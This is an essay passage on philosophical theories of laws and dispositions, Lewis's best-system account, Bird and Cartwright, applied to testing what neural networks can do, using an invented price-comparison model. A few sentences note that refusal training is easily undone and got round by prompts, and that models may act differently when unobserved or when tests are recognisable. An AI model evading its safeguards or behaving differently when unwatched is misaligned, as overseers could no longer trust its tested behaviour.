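Truths about the mosaic can be organised into many different deductive systems, each consisting of a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. One system is stronger than another if it rules out more of the ways the world might have been, and simpler if its axioms are fewer or shorter. Making a system stronger often makes it less simple. *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (Dorst 2018) illustrates the extremes with a list of every particle at every point, which is very strong but not at all simple, and the single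 axiom "stuff happens", which is simple but almost empty. The best system has the best balance of strength and simplicity. For Lewis, a generalisation that could have been false is a law if and only if it is an axiom or theorem of every true system that achieves a best balance.

Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, give Schrödinger's equation as a plausible law. A system without it would either omit a great many truths or need an enormous list of where particles are at each moment. The system doesn't need "All your children have brown hair" as a law, because a short list of the children and their hair colours implies it. Lewis later added a third virtue, fit, to allow for laws that state probabilities. A system has better fit the more probable it makes the actual course of events.

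On this view, a generalisation is a law because of its place in the best description of events. Laws depend on those events and do not make them happen.

### The choice of vocabulary

How simple a generalisation is depends on the words available to state it. Goodman's "grue" showed this, and Lewis noticed an extreme case. For any system $S$, we can invent a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where $S$ is true and to nothing in other worlds. "Everything is $F$" is then a single short axiom that implies everything $S$ does. If the competition allowed such predicates, this would be the only law. A tester could likewise define a reply as "typical" if it is exactly the reply that this network gives to that prompt. "All its replies are typical" would then be short and true, but it wouldn't help anyone predict a reply.

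Lewis once held that any set of things corresponds to a property and that no property is more natural than another. He later complained that on this view properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he therefore distinguished a small class of perfectly natural properties, which physics is supposed to discover. Competing systems may use only predicates that refer to these properties, which excludes both "grue" and $F$.

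Callender and Cohen object that nobody could tell which properties are perfectly natural. Suppose the same generalisation belongs to the simplest and strongest system in two worlds, but its terms refer to natural properties in only one. Someone who had seen the whole of history and had unlimited computing power still could not tell which world they were in, or whether the generalisation was a law.

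Lewis's restriction also allows few, if any, laws about networks. "Dollar", "question" and "correct reply" are not terms of fundamental physics. A translation into physics would have to list every arrangement of matter that counts as a dollar sign on a screen or in a computer's memory, and any system containing that list would no longer be simple.

### What would have happened

On Lewis's account, the counterfactual "If $A$ had been the case, $C$ would have been the case" is true if $C$ holds in the possible worlds where $A$ holds that are most similar to the actual world. Similarity depends, in strict order of priority, on avoiding widespread violations of the actual laws, matching the actual facts exactly over as large a region as possible, and avoiding small, local violations of the laws. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. So if a handle had been made of copper, it would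 have conducted heat, because the law about copper still holds in the most similar worlds where the handle is copper.

Critics ask why a Humean should hold the laws fixed and not, for instance, the existence of wombats, since on this account both are just facts about the mosaic. Lewis replied that the laws make a big difference to the character of a world. Marc Lange devised a case that this reply does not cover. Suppose that the universe had contained a single electron and nothing else. It seems true that, in that case, if further electrons had existed, they would have obeyed Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charged particles. This claim has the nested form

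$$A \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; (B \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; C),$$

where the arrow stands for "if it had been the case that …, it would have been the case that …". To evaluate it, Lewis's method goes first to a world with one electron. The best system of that world has no use for Coulomb's law, because no two charges ever meet there. The method then looks for the worlds most similar to *that* one in which there are more electrons, and nothing requires Coulomb's law to hold in them.

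Jaag and Loew, in *Humean laws and (nested) counterfactuals*, answer that people should keep the actual laws fixed through both steps, and they give a Humean reason. Nobody can apply the laws of physics to the complete state of the world, so to predict how a rock will move, physicists suppose that it is alone with the Earth's gravity and work out what would happen. The result is approximately true of the real rock. To check whether the simplification is safe, they add a distant object to the imagined situation and see whether the rock's path changes much. Both the prediction and the check are useful only if they use the actual laws. On this view, counterfactuals are tools for learning about the actual world, so a Humean need not suppose that they describe anything beyond it. Dorst similarly suggests that people use counterfactuals to interpret unexpected evidence by supposing that a hypothesis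 is true, applying the laws, and seeing whether the evidence would have followed.

This is a good answer to Lange's question about why anyone should hold the laws fixed. But it presupposes that people already know which generalisations are laws, and someone testing a network is still trying to find that out.

### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender argue in *A better best system account of lawhood* (2009) that a best-system theory should not compare the simplicity and strength of systems written in different vocabularies, should make it possible for people to find out what the laws are, and should allow for laws in sciences other than physics. Their theory drops perfectly natural properties. For any set $K$ of basic kinds, a true generalisation is a law *relative to $K$* if it belongs to every best system among those written in terms of $K$.

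Their main example comes from ecology. Malthus's law describes how a population of, say, rabbits grows from an initial size $P_0$ at a rate $r$:

$$P(t) = P_0 e^{rt}.$$

A generalisation in ecology can be a law relative to the kinds that ecologists use, even if nobody can derive it from physics. It can also have exceptions, because an incomplete generalisation may be so much simpler than a complete one that it still belongs in the best summary. "Everything is $F$" may be the best summary in terms of $F$, but that makes it a law only relative to a kind that nobody is interested in.

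Callender and Cohen let people systematise any domain they choose, and a domain can be as small as one network. A tester could pick kinds such as *price question*, *currency*, *gap between the bounds* and *correct reply*, and ask which system best summarises the network's behaviour in those terms. "This model answers price questions correctly" might then be a law relative to the tester's kinds.

Schrenk (2014), who arrived at a similar theory independently, argues in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws* that laws are partly relative to the vocabulary people choose, but not simply a matter of choice. People choose the vocabulary, but the world determines which patterns they can find with it. Some vocabularies suit the world so badly that no system is clearly best, and then there are no laws in those terms.

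### A worked example with invented numbers

To see how the balance works for the price model, suppose that testers made 1,000 runs. In 960, the prices were in dollars and every reply was correct. In the other 40, the prices were in lira and 20 replies were wrong.

One candidate summary is "always correct", with a list of the exceptions. The number of ways to choose 20 runs out of 1,000 is so large that identifying the right 20 takes

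$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{20} \approx 138 \text{ bits},$$

or about 140. Another candidate is "correct, except that in lira each reply is a coin toss". It needs one bit for each lira run to record how the toss came out, 40 in all, plus the cost of its extra clause. It is therefore the shorter description if the clause costs less than about 100 bits.

The length of the clause depends on the vocabulary. Picking "lira" from about 1,000 terms takes 10 bits. If "except" and "coin toss" take another 20, the total is 70 bits, half the length of the "always correct" summary. If the vocabulary has no word for any currency, the clause has to identify the 40 lira runs by number, which takes about 238 bits instead of 10, and "always correct" becomes the better summary of the same events.

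| Invented record of 1,000 runs | "Always correct" plus a list of exceptions | "Coin toss in lira" plus the results of the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in lira, 20 of them wrong | 138 bits | 30 + 40 = 70 bits |
| The same, with no word for currency | 138 bits | 258 + 40 = 298 bits |
| 4 in lira, 2 of them wrong | 19 bits | 30 + 4 = 34 bits |
| None in lira, none wrong | 0 bits | 30 + 0 = 30 bits |

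If the testers had used only dollars, the simpler rule would have been the best summary of their results, but it would have been false, since this model fails half the time in lira. More dollar runs would not have helped, because the clause about lira would still have added 30 bits and saved none. Even a few lira runs might not be enough, because with four runs and two failures, listing the failures as exceptions takes fewer bits than mentioning the currency.

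Description length only illustrates the balance between simplicity and strength, and is not Lewis's own measure. Lewis gave no unit for either and didn't specify how much of one should be given up for the other. Comparing bit counts doesn't require such a trade-off, because every candidate must reproduce the whole record, so the candidates are equally informative and differ only in length. Lewis's systems may leave things out, so they can also differ in how informative they are.

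### Exceptions

The generalisation "always correct" is strictly false if there are 20 failures, and Lewis considered only true systems as candidates for the best system. Schrenk solves this by writing the exceptions into the law. "Tigers have black and orange stripes" is false because there are albino tigers, but "all tigers except these individuals have black and orange stripes" is true and may still be simple enough to belong to the best system for biology. No biologist could complete the list of exceptions, so Schrenk imagines an omniscient being who could. He takes the biologist's proviso "other things being equal" to express trust that the completed statement would belong to the best system.

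Schrenk also compares laws that list their exceptions with probabilistic laws, the two kinds of candidate in the example. A probabilistic law is simpler because it has no list, but a law with a list is stronger because it specifies what happens in each case. Which one belongs to the best system depends on what else is in that system. Schrenk intends the lists only for exceptions that scientists cannot describe in general terms. The failures in lira are partly of this kind. The word "lira" describes the group in which they all occur, but the tester has no terms that separate the 20 wrong replies from the 20 right ones.

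Backmann and Reutlinger argue in *Better Best Systems* that a list of exceptions does not serve the purpose of a proviso, because people who hear that a certain albino tiger is an exception want to know what about the tiger or its circumstances made it one. This objection is serious for networks, since a list of 20 failed runs doesn't help anyone predict the next reply, while the clause about lira does, even though it gives only a probability.

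They add that the conditions behind an exception often lie outside the science's own vocabulary. An earthquake can upset an economic law, for instance, but "earthquake" is not a term of economics. The price model could have the same problem if its failures depended on how the software divides a lira amount into fragments of text, which a vocabulary of prices and replies cannot express. The tester could then add terms for fragments. Backmann and Reutlinger warn that adding lower-level terms may make the higher-level laws redundant, a difficulty that Cohen and Callender wanted to escape. This is a problem for someone who wants ecology or economics to have laws of its own, but a tester doesn't need price questions to have their own laws and can add whatever terms improve the summary.

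Their other main objection concerns idealised laws. Economists state the law of demand for perfectly competitive markets, and real markets are hardly ever perfectly competitive. The law is false if it is about real markets. If it is about perfectly competitive ones, it has almost no instances, so it adds almost no strength to a summary of what happens. Some claims about networks, such as "the model answers correctly when nothing in the prompt distracts it", have the same form. If no actual prompt is free of distractions, there is no reason to include this claim in the summary, however useful developers find it.

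### Which facts the summary should cover

Lewis wanted laws to summarise the fundamental facts of physics. Dorst wants them to summarise observable, large-scale events, because scientists propose laws and fundamental kinds together to make sense of such events. Dorst also replaces Lewis's balance of simplicity and strength with a set of virtues, such as wide applicability, that make a system useful for prediction to creatures with human limits. Dorst argues that it would otherwise be unclear why anyone cares what the laws are. This change is attractive for a network because a user needs a rule that makes predictions from what they can see before the run, such as the wording and the currency. But Dorst's proposal does not settle the important question of which of the network's runs count as events to summarise.

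The tester has only the *test record*. If the summary covers only this record, the tester can work it out, but two testers with different records would find different laws for the same network. The tester who tested the model only on dollars would count "always correct" as a law and, holding it fixed, conclude that the model would have been right in lira. Few Humeans would accept this, since Lewis's mosaic includes the whole of history.

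Summarising *every run the model ever makes* is closer to what Lewis had in mind. If customers send lira prompts next year, the model's failures on them will count against "always correct" today, even though nobody knows about them yet. But the laws then depend on what customers happen to ask. If the owners delete the model before anyone tries lira, "always correct" is the best summary of all its runs, and the false counterfactual comes out true again.

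Dewar and Weatherall raise a general form of this objection against Humeanism. They imagine a world with three kinds of particle: rock, paper and scissor. Paper always annihilates rock, scissor always annihilates paper, and rock and scissor have never met. A scientist called Lucy prepares to bring them together, but the world ends just before she does. Most people would say that Lucy missed the chance to learn something. A Humean apparently has to say that there was no law about rock and scissor, and so nothing to learn. Or the Humean can say that the laws for the other pairs already imply a result, for example that rock would win. Dewar and Weatherall reply that running the experiment then looks like a waste of money, because the law is guaranteed to hold as long as nobody does.

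The price model fits both halves of this dilemma, because if nobody ever uses lira, the best summary of its runs either doesn't cover lira or gives the wrong answer about it. Jaag and Loew's treatment of nested counterfactuals helps only people who know of the actual failures in lira. They can hold the coin-toss rule fixed and correctly conclude that "had customers used only dollars, then had one of them used lira, the model would have been as likely to fail as to succeed". Owners whose customers really did use only dollars would hold "always correct" fixed and get the wrong result.

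Bhogal's *Humeanism about Laws of Nature* describes a related objection. A world containing only a single particle moving at constant velocity fits Newton's laws, but it also fits the law that everything always moves at constant velocity. So there seem to be two possible worlds with the same events but different laws. Humeans most often respond by denying that both are possible. A Humean who summarises only a network's runs cannot give this response, because engineers can build two networks that give the same replies in every run they ever make but would have given different replies in lira.

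But the two networks have different weights, and weights are actual facts. This suggests summarising the network's *whole input-output function*, which pairs every possible prompt with the reply that the weights determine. The link between a prompt and the network's output is only arithmetic, so this doesn't require adding necessary connections to the facts being summarised, as Heather Demarest's version of the best-system theory, mentioned by Bhogal, does. Confidence that the computer does the arithmetic correctly rests on the laws of electronics, which a Humean can treat as part of the best summary of a vast number of actual events.

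With this choice the rock-and-scissor objection is much weaker. There is a fact about what the model would reply in lira, whether or not anyone asks, and the tester has a reason to ask because nobody knows the whole function. The choice does depart from Callender and Cohen, who expect the best systems of physics and ecology to assign different chances to the same event and deny that physics has priority. For a network, an engineer can settle such disagreements. If a summary in terms of prices implies that a reply will be correct and the arithmetic implies that it will be wrong, the engineer can enter the prompt. The reply will match the arithmetic, so the arithmetic has priority over the summary.

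Most possible prompts are gibberish, so if a summary of the whole function counts them all equally, price questions hardly affect it. If prompts count in proportion to their expected use, the laws again depend on the customers. Simplicity also matters less relative to strength than it did in the record of 1,000 runs, where no clause of more than about 100 bits was worth including. With one bit for each of the roughly four billion possible questions about dollar prices, a complete list of the answers would take four billion bits. Listing the model's eight billion weights at 16 bits each would take 128 billion bits. If a model is right 96 per cent of the time, "always correct" plus its exceptions takes about one billion bits. An extra clause that shortened this by one part in a thousand would save a million bits, so it would be worth including even if it ran to many pages. The best summary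 of the whole function may therefore include "always correct" only as its first line, if at all, and be far more complicated than anything a tester would think of writing down.

### Categories that match the network's behaviour

Whichever facts the summary covers, its quality depends on the categories people use to write it. Suppose that the price model fails in lira exactly when the software splits the price into three fragments of text, and that this happened in 20 of the 40 lira runs. A tester with no term for fragments will find that the model is right half the time. The best summary this tester can write is that each lira reply has an even chance of being right, and nothing in the record contradicts it. If next month's prices are longer and the software splits nine in ten of them into three fragments, the model will be wrong nine times in ten. A rule based on the number of fragments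 would have fitted the original record without exception and predicted the change.

Ecologists can observe rabbits for years and drop any category that yields no good generalisations. A tester of neural networks usually takes the categories from the task, for example by treating a price as a number regardless of currency. But training doesn't require the network's replies to depend on those categories. The classifier that relied on snow used a category that people could recognise once they looked for it, and images altered to fool classifiers suggest that networks also use some categories that people can't see. The best-system account allows a tester to add a category at any time but includes no method for finding the one that is missing.

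The account therefore supports the step from dollars to lira only if the categories people use to describe prompts match those the network's replies depend on. A test record can be some evidence of a match, because if the categories were badly wrong, a varied record would usually contain many exceptions that no short clause could describe, like the 20 failures in lira. A record in which every price is in dollars provides no such evidence about currency.

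## Generalisations as the work of causal powers

If the owners delete the price model before anyone asks about lira, a summary of its runs either leaves lira out or gets it wrong. On the causal-powers account, the deletion doesn't change what the model would have replied, because that depends on what the model was like, not on whether anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions notes that nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. A glass that nobody ever strikes can still be fragile. Humeans accept this too, but they hold that dispositions depend on the pattern of events, and the causal-powers account reverses that dependence.

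### Laws that follow from the nature of properties

Lewis's mosaic contains properties such as charge but no laws, so charged things could have behaved quite differently. In some other possible world, two electrons attract each other. Bird (2005), in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, points out that the Humeans' best-known rivals, including David Armstrong, add a relation of necessity between properties but also think that properties could have had different effects. Brian Ellis, Bird and others deny this. Giannotti (2021) defines their view, dispositional essentialism, as the claim that many or all of the world's fundamental properties are essentially dispositional. On this view, a property that did not make electrons repel each other in the right conditions would not be negative charge.

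Bird derives laws from such properties by way of the conditional analysis of dispositions. A disposition $D$ has a stimulus $S$ and a manifestation $M$. In the case of fragility, the stimulus is a blow and the manifestation is breaking. A thing $x$ has the disposition if and only if it would show the manifestation if it received the stimulus:

$$Dx \;\leftrightarrow\; (Sx \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; Mx).$$

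Cartwright and Merlussi (2016), in *Are laws of nature consistent with contingency?*, set out the derivation step by step. Suppose that a thing has $D$ and receives $S$. Because it has $D$, it would show $M$ if it received $S$. It has received $S$, so it shows $M$. This reasoning works for any thing whatever, so

$$\forall x\,\big((Dx \land Sx) \rightarrow Mx\big).$$

If $D$ belongs to the nature of a property, the analysis holds necessarily, and so does the law. Bird uses this to separate laws from accidents. Every sphere of gold and every lasting sphere of uranium-235 has a mass below 10 tonnes. Nothing in gold's dispositions rules out a heavier sphere, so the regularity about gold is an accident. The regularity about uranium is a law because a 10-tonne sphere would start a chain reaction and explode.

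Bird argues that a law of nature can be necessary even if many people find it obvious that it could have been different. For example, salt dissolves in water in every possible world where salt exists, even though it seems that it might not have. Salt could not exist without the electrical attraction that Coulomb's law describes, and the same law ensures that it dissolves. Bird has no clear answer to an objection from classical physics, where a body's resistance to acceleration is always proportional to its gravitational pull. These look like two different dispositions, and neither seems to imply the other, so the law that connects them does not follow from the nature of either.

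If the price model has the power to compare three amounts whatever currency sign precedes them, then it would have answered correctly in lira. But it is hard to find out whether it has this power. Physicists can learn the powers of uranium-235 because many samples share them, and anyone who identifies a new lump as uranium-235 can rely on what earlier samples did. A trained network shares its weights only with its own copies, and another network with the same design and test score may behave differently in new situations. The causal-powers account therefore gives good reason to expect an exact copy to do in lira whatever the original would do, but it does not help us work out what the original would do.

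Arguments for the powers of electrons may not carry over to networks. Bird argues in *Overpowering* that even if fundamental properties are powers, this does not give the insight others have claimed into non-fundamental matters such as causation, representation and free will. Other philosophers accept powers at every level. Someone who explains the price model's success by a causal power needs this broader view, because an ability to compare prices is far from fundamental physics.

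### Finks, masks and mimics

The simple conditional analysis is false, as Bird admits. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* reports that this view is now widely shared, but was not before the 1990s. The counterexamples involve finks, masks and mimics, and each has a counterpart in networks.

A *fink* removes a disposition when the stimulus arrives. Bird, following Charlie Martin, imagines an object that is brittle because it is cold, attached to a device that heats it the moment anyone strikes it. The object is brittle when struck but does not break, because the heat removes its brittleness. The same could happen to a network if software trained the price model a little on each incoming prompt before the model replied, and training on a lira prompt spoiled its ability to compare amounts. The original weights would have produced the right answer, but they have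 changed by the time the model replies. The extra training could also supply an ability that the model lacked when the prompt arrived. A tester can rule out both cases by freezing the weights.

A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. Arsenic is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has taken an antidote. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that can produce some kind of harmful text and a filter that blocks every such output before a user sees it. The model and filter together cannot produce the text for anyone, but the model still can, and would if someone removed the filter.

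A *mimic* produces the effect without the disposition. In Bird's example, a sturdy cast-iron pot would break if someone knocked it, because it is attached to a bomb with a sensitive detonator. Memorised answers can similarly mimic the ability to do arithmetic. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A network that had stored the sums of 1,000 of these pairs and could not add the others would get full marks on a test that used only the stored pairs. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorised one of the standard datasets.

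A tester infers a disposition from good answers, then infers from the disposition what the network would do next. Mimics undermine the first inference, because the good answers may have another source. Finks and masks undermine the second, because a network that has the disposition may still fail to show it. Bird's derivation of laws uses only the second inference, so Bird can leave mimics to a footnote, but for a tester mimics are at least as serious a problem as masks.

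Bird repairs the derivation by adding a condition: things with $D$ that receive $S$ show $M$ if finks and masks are absent. He counts this as an advantage, since many scientific laws hold only when nothing interferes. Planets move in ellipses unless another body pulls them off course, and arsenic makes people ill unless they have taken an antidote or built up a tolerance. Toxicologists can name the antidotes to arsenic, but where nobody can list the interfering factors, the repaired law comes close to "it will do this unless something stops it", which no failure could refute.

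David Lewis revised the conditional to deal with finks. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, finds that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples, and instead represents dispositions with networks of causal relations. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, analyses dispositions using equations that link causes to effects, aiming to handle masks, mimics and other problems. Such models can show exactly how a mask interrupts the path from stimulus to manifestation, but the modeller must already know about the mask to include it as a variable.

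### Capacities and nomological machines

Many laws hold only when nothing interferes, and in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* the philosopher Nancy Cartwright draws the more radical conclusion that regularities are rare and appear only where something produces them. Cartwright calls what produces them a *nomological machine*, which is a fixed enough arrangement of components, with stable enough capacities, to produce regular behaviour when it operates repeatedly in a stable enough environment. Some occur naturally, but people have to build most of them.

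The planets are Cartwright's main example. The components are the sun, with mass $M$, and a planet, with mass $m$, at a distance $r$ from each other. Each has the capacity to attract the other with a force of

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. The arrangement also needs *shielding*, which here means that no other large body is near enough to disturb it. Under these conditions the planet moves in an ellipse. When astronomers found that Uranus did not move as they had calculated, the fault lay in the assumption about shielding, and the disturbing body turned out to be Neptune.

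A capacity, in Cartwright's sense, can have different effects in different arrangements. Like charges repel, but Cartwright cites an example by Towfic Shomar in which repulsion brings two electrons closer together. One stays in a cylinder, while the other shoots out of the open end into a magnetic field, which bends its path into an insulated chamber attached to the cylinder. A tax on a product usually raises its price, but it can lower the price in an economy where two products affect each other's supply and demand. Physicists can predict results like the electrons' movement because they know the strength of each capacity and have rules for what happens when several act together, such as the rule for adding forces. Cartwright and Merlussi doubt that there is always such a rule. When a magnet pulls at the back of an earring stuck in debris between floorboards, physics has a rule for the magnet's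 force and one for gravity, but perhaps none for the debris.

A test set-up looks much like a nomological machine. Besides the network, it includes software that splits text into fragments, a procedure for choosing each fragment of the reply, and a template that turns three amounts into a question. These parts stay fixed during the test. The tester runs the set-up a thousand times, each time with a single, cleanly worded question and no earlier conversation. If nearly every answer is right, the regularity is real, but on Cartwright's view it belongs to the whole arrangement. Harding and Sharadin note how much the parts around the network matter. Changes to the prompt, the procedure for choosing fragments and even the way the software splits text have all improved models' scores.

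The resemblance ends when the arrangement changes. Newton's successors could add Jupiter to it and calculate the new orbit, because they knew what each mass contributes and how the contributions combine. A tester who swaps the dollar signs for lira signs has no comparable calculation. The rules for combining a network's weights are known exactly, but using them to work out the reply to a prompt amounts to running the test on that prompt. To predict the replies to lira prompts in general, the tester would need to know what larger parts of the network contribute to comparing amounts, and whether the currency sign affects any of those parts.

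The tester also knows less about shielding than the astronomers did. The astronomers knew that anything disturbing Uranus had to exert a force, and where to look for it. The clean wording and lack of earlier conversation may protect the price model from many disturbances, but nobody chose them with a list of disturbances in mind. When real customers write to the model, some of this shielding disappears, and the tester does not know which parts mattered.

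### Ability as success when a model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin apply the idea behind the conditional analysis to language models. They want an account of ability that meets three requirements. Reliable success should count for more than a single success, since a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a perfect answer. A failure with one prompt should not prove inability, since the same model may succeed with another. And coincidental success should not count as evidence of ability.

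Harding and Sharadin think that most researchers implicitly regard a model as able to do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it does the task reliably. This view meets the first two requirements but not the third. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary vase expert, Kevin, who always distinguishes Ming vases from forgeries because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test. They therefore add a condition taken from the philosophy of human action. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries to do the task.

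"Tries" here does not imply a will or an intention. A model counts as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin judge explanations by what they predict about changed circumstances, and this leads to a behavioural test with two conditions:

- the output changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task;
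- the output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that does not matter to the task.

Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it replies 57. If it is trying to add, the reply should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" is written as "plus". If the user had first told the model to reply 57 to everything, the reply would still be correct, but it would not change when 23 became 24, so the model would not be trying to add. If the user had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, 57 would be correct, but the reply would probably change when the user reworded the question, so it would fail the second condition. A model can also try to add and get the wrong answer, because a wrong answer can meet both conditions.

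To test whether a model has an ability, the tester runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards every output produced when the model was not trying, and scores the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when the tester has to discard many outputs.

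In the price task, moving the price outside the bounds matters, but swapping dollars for lira does not. So if the model will be used with lira prices, the test for trying requires lira prompts, and the tester has to check how the model answers them before calling it able. Suppose the model answers every dollar question correctly but gets half of them wrong when the same amounts are in lira. Half of the dollar replies then fail the second condition, because the reply changes with the currency. The tester discards these, and all the remaining dollar replies are correct. Surprisingly, the model therefore still counts as able to compare prices, with a warning about the number of discarded replies.

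This may be the right verdict about ability, since people who can swim may not be able to swim in a storm. But it means that the model can have the ability even if it would not have answered correctly in lira. Harding and Sharadin also describe deployment-specific abilities, for which the tester draws questions from the intended use and varies only what can vary there. In this sense, Kevin can do the job for an auctioneer who will only show him vases he has memorised. Deployment-specific ability is closer to what the owners of the price model want to know, but to establish it they need to know what the model will encounter in use.

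The notion of trying is most helpful where training changes what a model does without changing what it can do. Developers often use people's ratings of a model's replies to train it to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most abilities, this makes the model try less often but does not affect whether it succeeds when it tries. They point out that a little further training undoes the refusals and that suitable prompts get round them. A harder case for them is a model trained so well that no prompt could make it try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to call it able. They mention an amendment that would require the action to be available to the model in practice, which for a language model means having an appreciable probability of producing it.

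The account also depends on judging which explanation of an output is best, and Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour never fully settles this. They add that opacity makes this judgement harder to make about models than about people, because researchers cannot make the same background assumptions about a model's workings. They think researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model and alter its internal states.

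### Measuring a disposition without knowing its mechanism

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also treat abilities as dispositions, but want to measure them on a scale. They compare an ordinary test score to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with eight odd indicators, including marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of the eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5 per cent". Hotter tea will tend to score higher, but the number depends on which indicators were available, and it gives no basis for predictions outside the range already tested.

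In place of a single score they propose to estimate a function,

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$ given features of the context, $\pi$, and features of the system, $\theta$. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes. If the features in $\pi$ make a task harder or easier, the function describes a capability. If they make the behaviour more or less attractive, it describes a propensity, such as a tendency to give forbidden advice when the user sounds desperate or when nobody seems to be watching.

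Their example of a capability is arithmetic. The tester first proposes that success depends on the number of steps in a calculation, the number of digits and the difficulty of the carrying. These features must be measurable without looking at how models perform. Otherwise "difficult" would mean "often answered wrongly", and difficulty could not explain the errors. The tester then varies all three features and maps the results. The map might show that accuracy declines slowly as numbers get longer and drops sharply beyond a certain number of steps.

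Voudouris and colleagues insist that a disposition is more than a statistical regularity. It must have a *causal basis*, meaning that properties of the system and its context together cause the behaviour. But they hold that a tester needs only evidence that this causal relationship exists, not an understanding of the mechanism behind it. People can measure how hard a blow must be to break a glass without knowing anything about the glass's molecules. They conclude that measuring dispositions is logically independent of research into networks' internal mechanisms.

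This is partly right. Every network meets the bare requirement of a causal basis, because its weights and the prompt together cause the reply. The classifier that relied on snow met it too. The tester needs to discover which features of the context affect the reply, and controlled variation can reveal this even when the system is opaque. If replies change when only the currency sign changes, the sign affects them, whatever the mechanism. The map can therefore support claims about untried prompts within the range the tester has varied.

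Voudouris and colleagues also hope to extrapolate to contexts that nobody can safely test, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it until it breaks. But engineers know a good deal about how materials fail, including the signs that a linear trend is about to end. A map of a network's behaviour does not, on its own, provide such signs. A tester who had varied the gap between the bounds only within the range where Alpaca did well might have seen no trend, and would then have extrapolated to equally good answers for a gap of one dollar. Theories of what makes a task hard might help to predict where performance will change, but to know that they apply to a given network, people need either tests in the new range or some knowledge of how the network does the task.

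Choosing the features is an even more basic difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models, or which cues are most likely to elicit deception. They regard finding out as the central task of the new science and compare it to early work on thermometers, which made progress even though its theories of heat were wrong.

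The comparison with thermometers is encouraging for the long run, but an unknown feature affects the measurements that people make now. Let $k$ be the number of fragments into which the software splits a price, a feature for which the tester in the earlier lira example had no term. The probability of a correct reply in lira that this tester measures is an average over $k$:

$$p(v \mid \text{lira}, \theta) = \sum_k p(v \mid \text{lira}, k, \theta)\; p(k \mid \text{lira}).$$

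The last factor describes the test prompts and not the network, so the measured probability can change when prices get longer, even if the network stays the same. Voudouris and colleagues want dispositions to be stable properties of the system itself, so by their standard this probability does not yet measure a disposition.

A Humean, who thinks that causes are patterns of events, could accept nearly everything in these two proposals. Neither requires properties to be powers by their nature, and varying the context and watching the replies makes equally good sense on the Humean view. A Humean summary would also leave out the feature $k$, with the same effect on its predictions.

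### Powers that people know only from test results

Cartwright contrasts two capacities, charge and irritability, each of which can show in many ways. Scientists can find out whether a body is charged without waiting for it to attract or repel anything as Coulomb's law describes, but the only evidence that someone is irritable is that they get irritated. An opaque network's power to compare prices is more like irritability, because its basis must lie in the weights but nobody can yet identify it there.

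Until somebody can, the power adds nothing to the evidence. Cartwright discusses a more general objection, that any reason for believing in a capacity must come from observed behaviour, so people should be able to draw the same conclusions from the behaviour alone. Cartwright replies that there is no record of pure behaviour. People experience a world of aspirins that relieve headaches and pinches that hurt, and a description without any capacities in it is a philosopher's invention. This reply is fair for aspirins but much weaker for a network, because the log of a test is a record of pure behaviour. It is a list of prompts and replies, and a program can compare the replies with the correct answers without assuming anything about what the network has the power to do.

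The log of dollar questions fits a power to compare amounts and fits equally well a power to compare only amounts with dollar signs in front of them. These two powers imply different things about lira. A tester who prefers the first because it is simpler is using the Humean's criterion, and may be wrong for the same reasons. Armstrong argued that a regularity is evidence of some necessary connection behind it. Even if he is right, a tester cannot tell from the regularity in the log which connection it is.

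Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the *strength* of a disposition, which is how likely it is to show itself in the conditions that normally elicit it, from its *robustness*, which is how wide a range of conditions will elicit it. A dog that sits every time its master tells it to but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a robust one. A score of 100 per cent on dollar questions is evidence of a strong disposition, whereas the question about lira concerns robustness.

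The masks are also unknown. Something in a customer's message might block an ability that the tests revealed. The tests might also contain something, perhaps a sign that they are tests, that blocks a tendency that would appear in use. Suppose the price model gives a wrong answer in lira. It may lack the power to compare amounts in lira, or it may have that power but something else in the prompt masks it. Someone who believes the model has the power can always choose the second explanation, and unless they can say what the mask is, no number of wrong answers will count against their belief.

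## Whether either account justifies expecting a pattern to continue

Some believers in necessary connections claim that their view can justify induction and that Humeanism cannot. If something in nature makes copper conduct heat, they argue, people have a reason to expect the next piece of copper to conduct it too. For a Humean, each piece's conducting heat is a separate fact, and nothing ties the next piece to the earlier ones. Although the dispute is about laws of nature, it concerns the step from a pattern in observed cases to the same pattern in others, as in the step from dollars to lira.

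### Armstrong's inference and Beebee's reply

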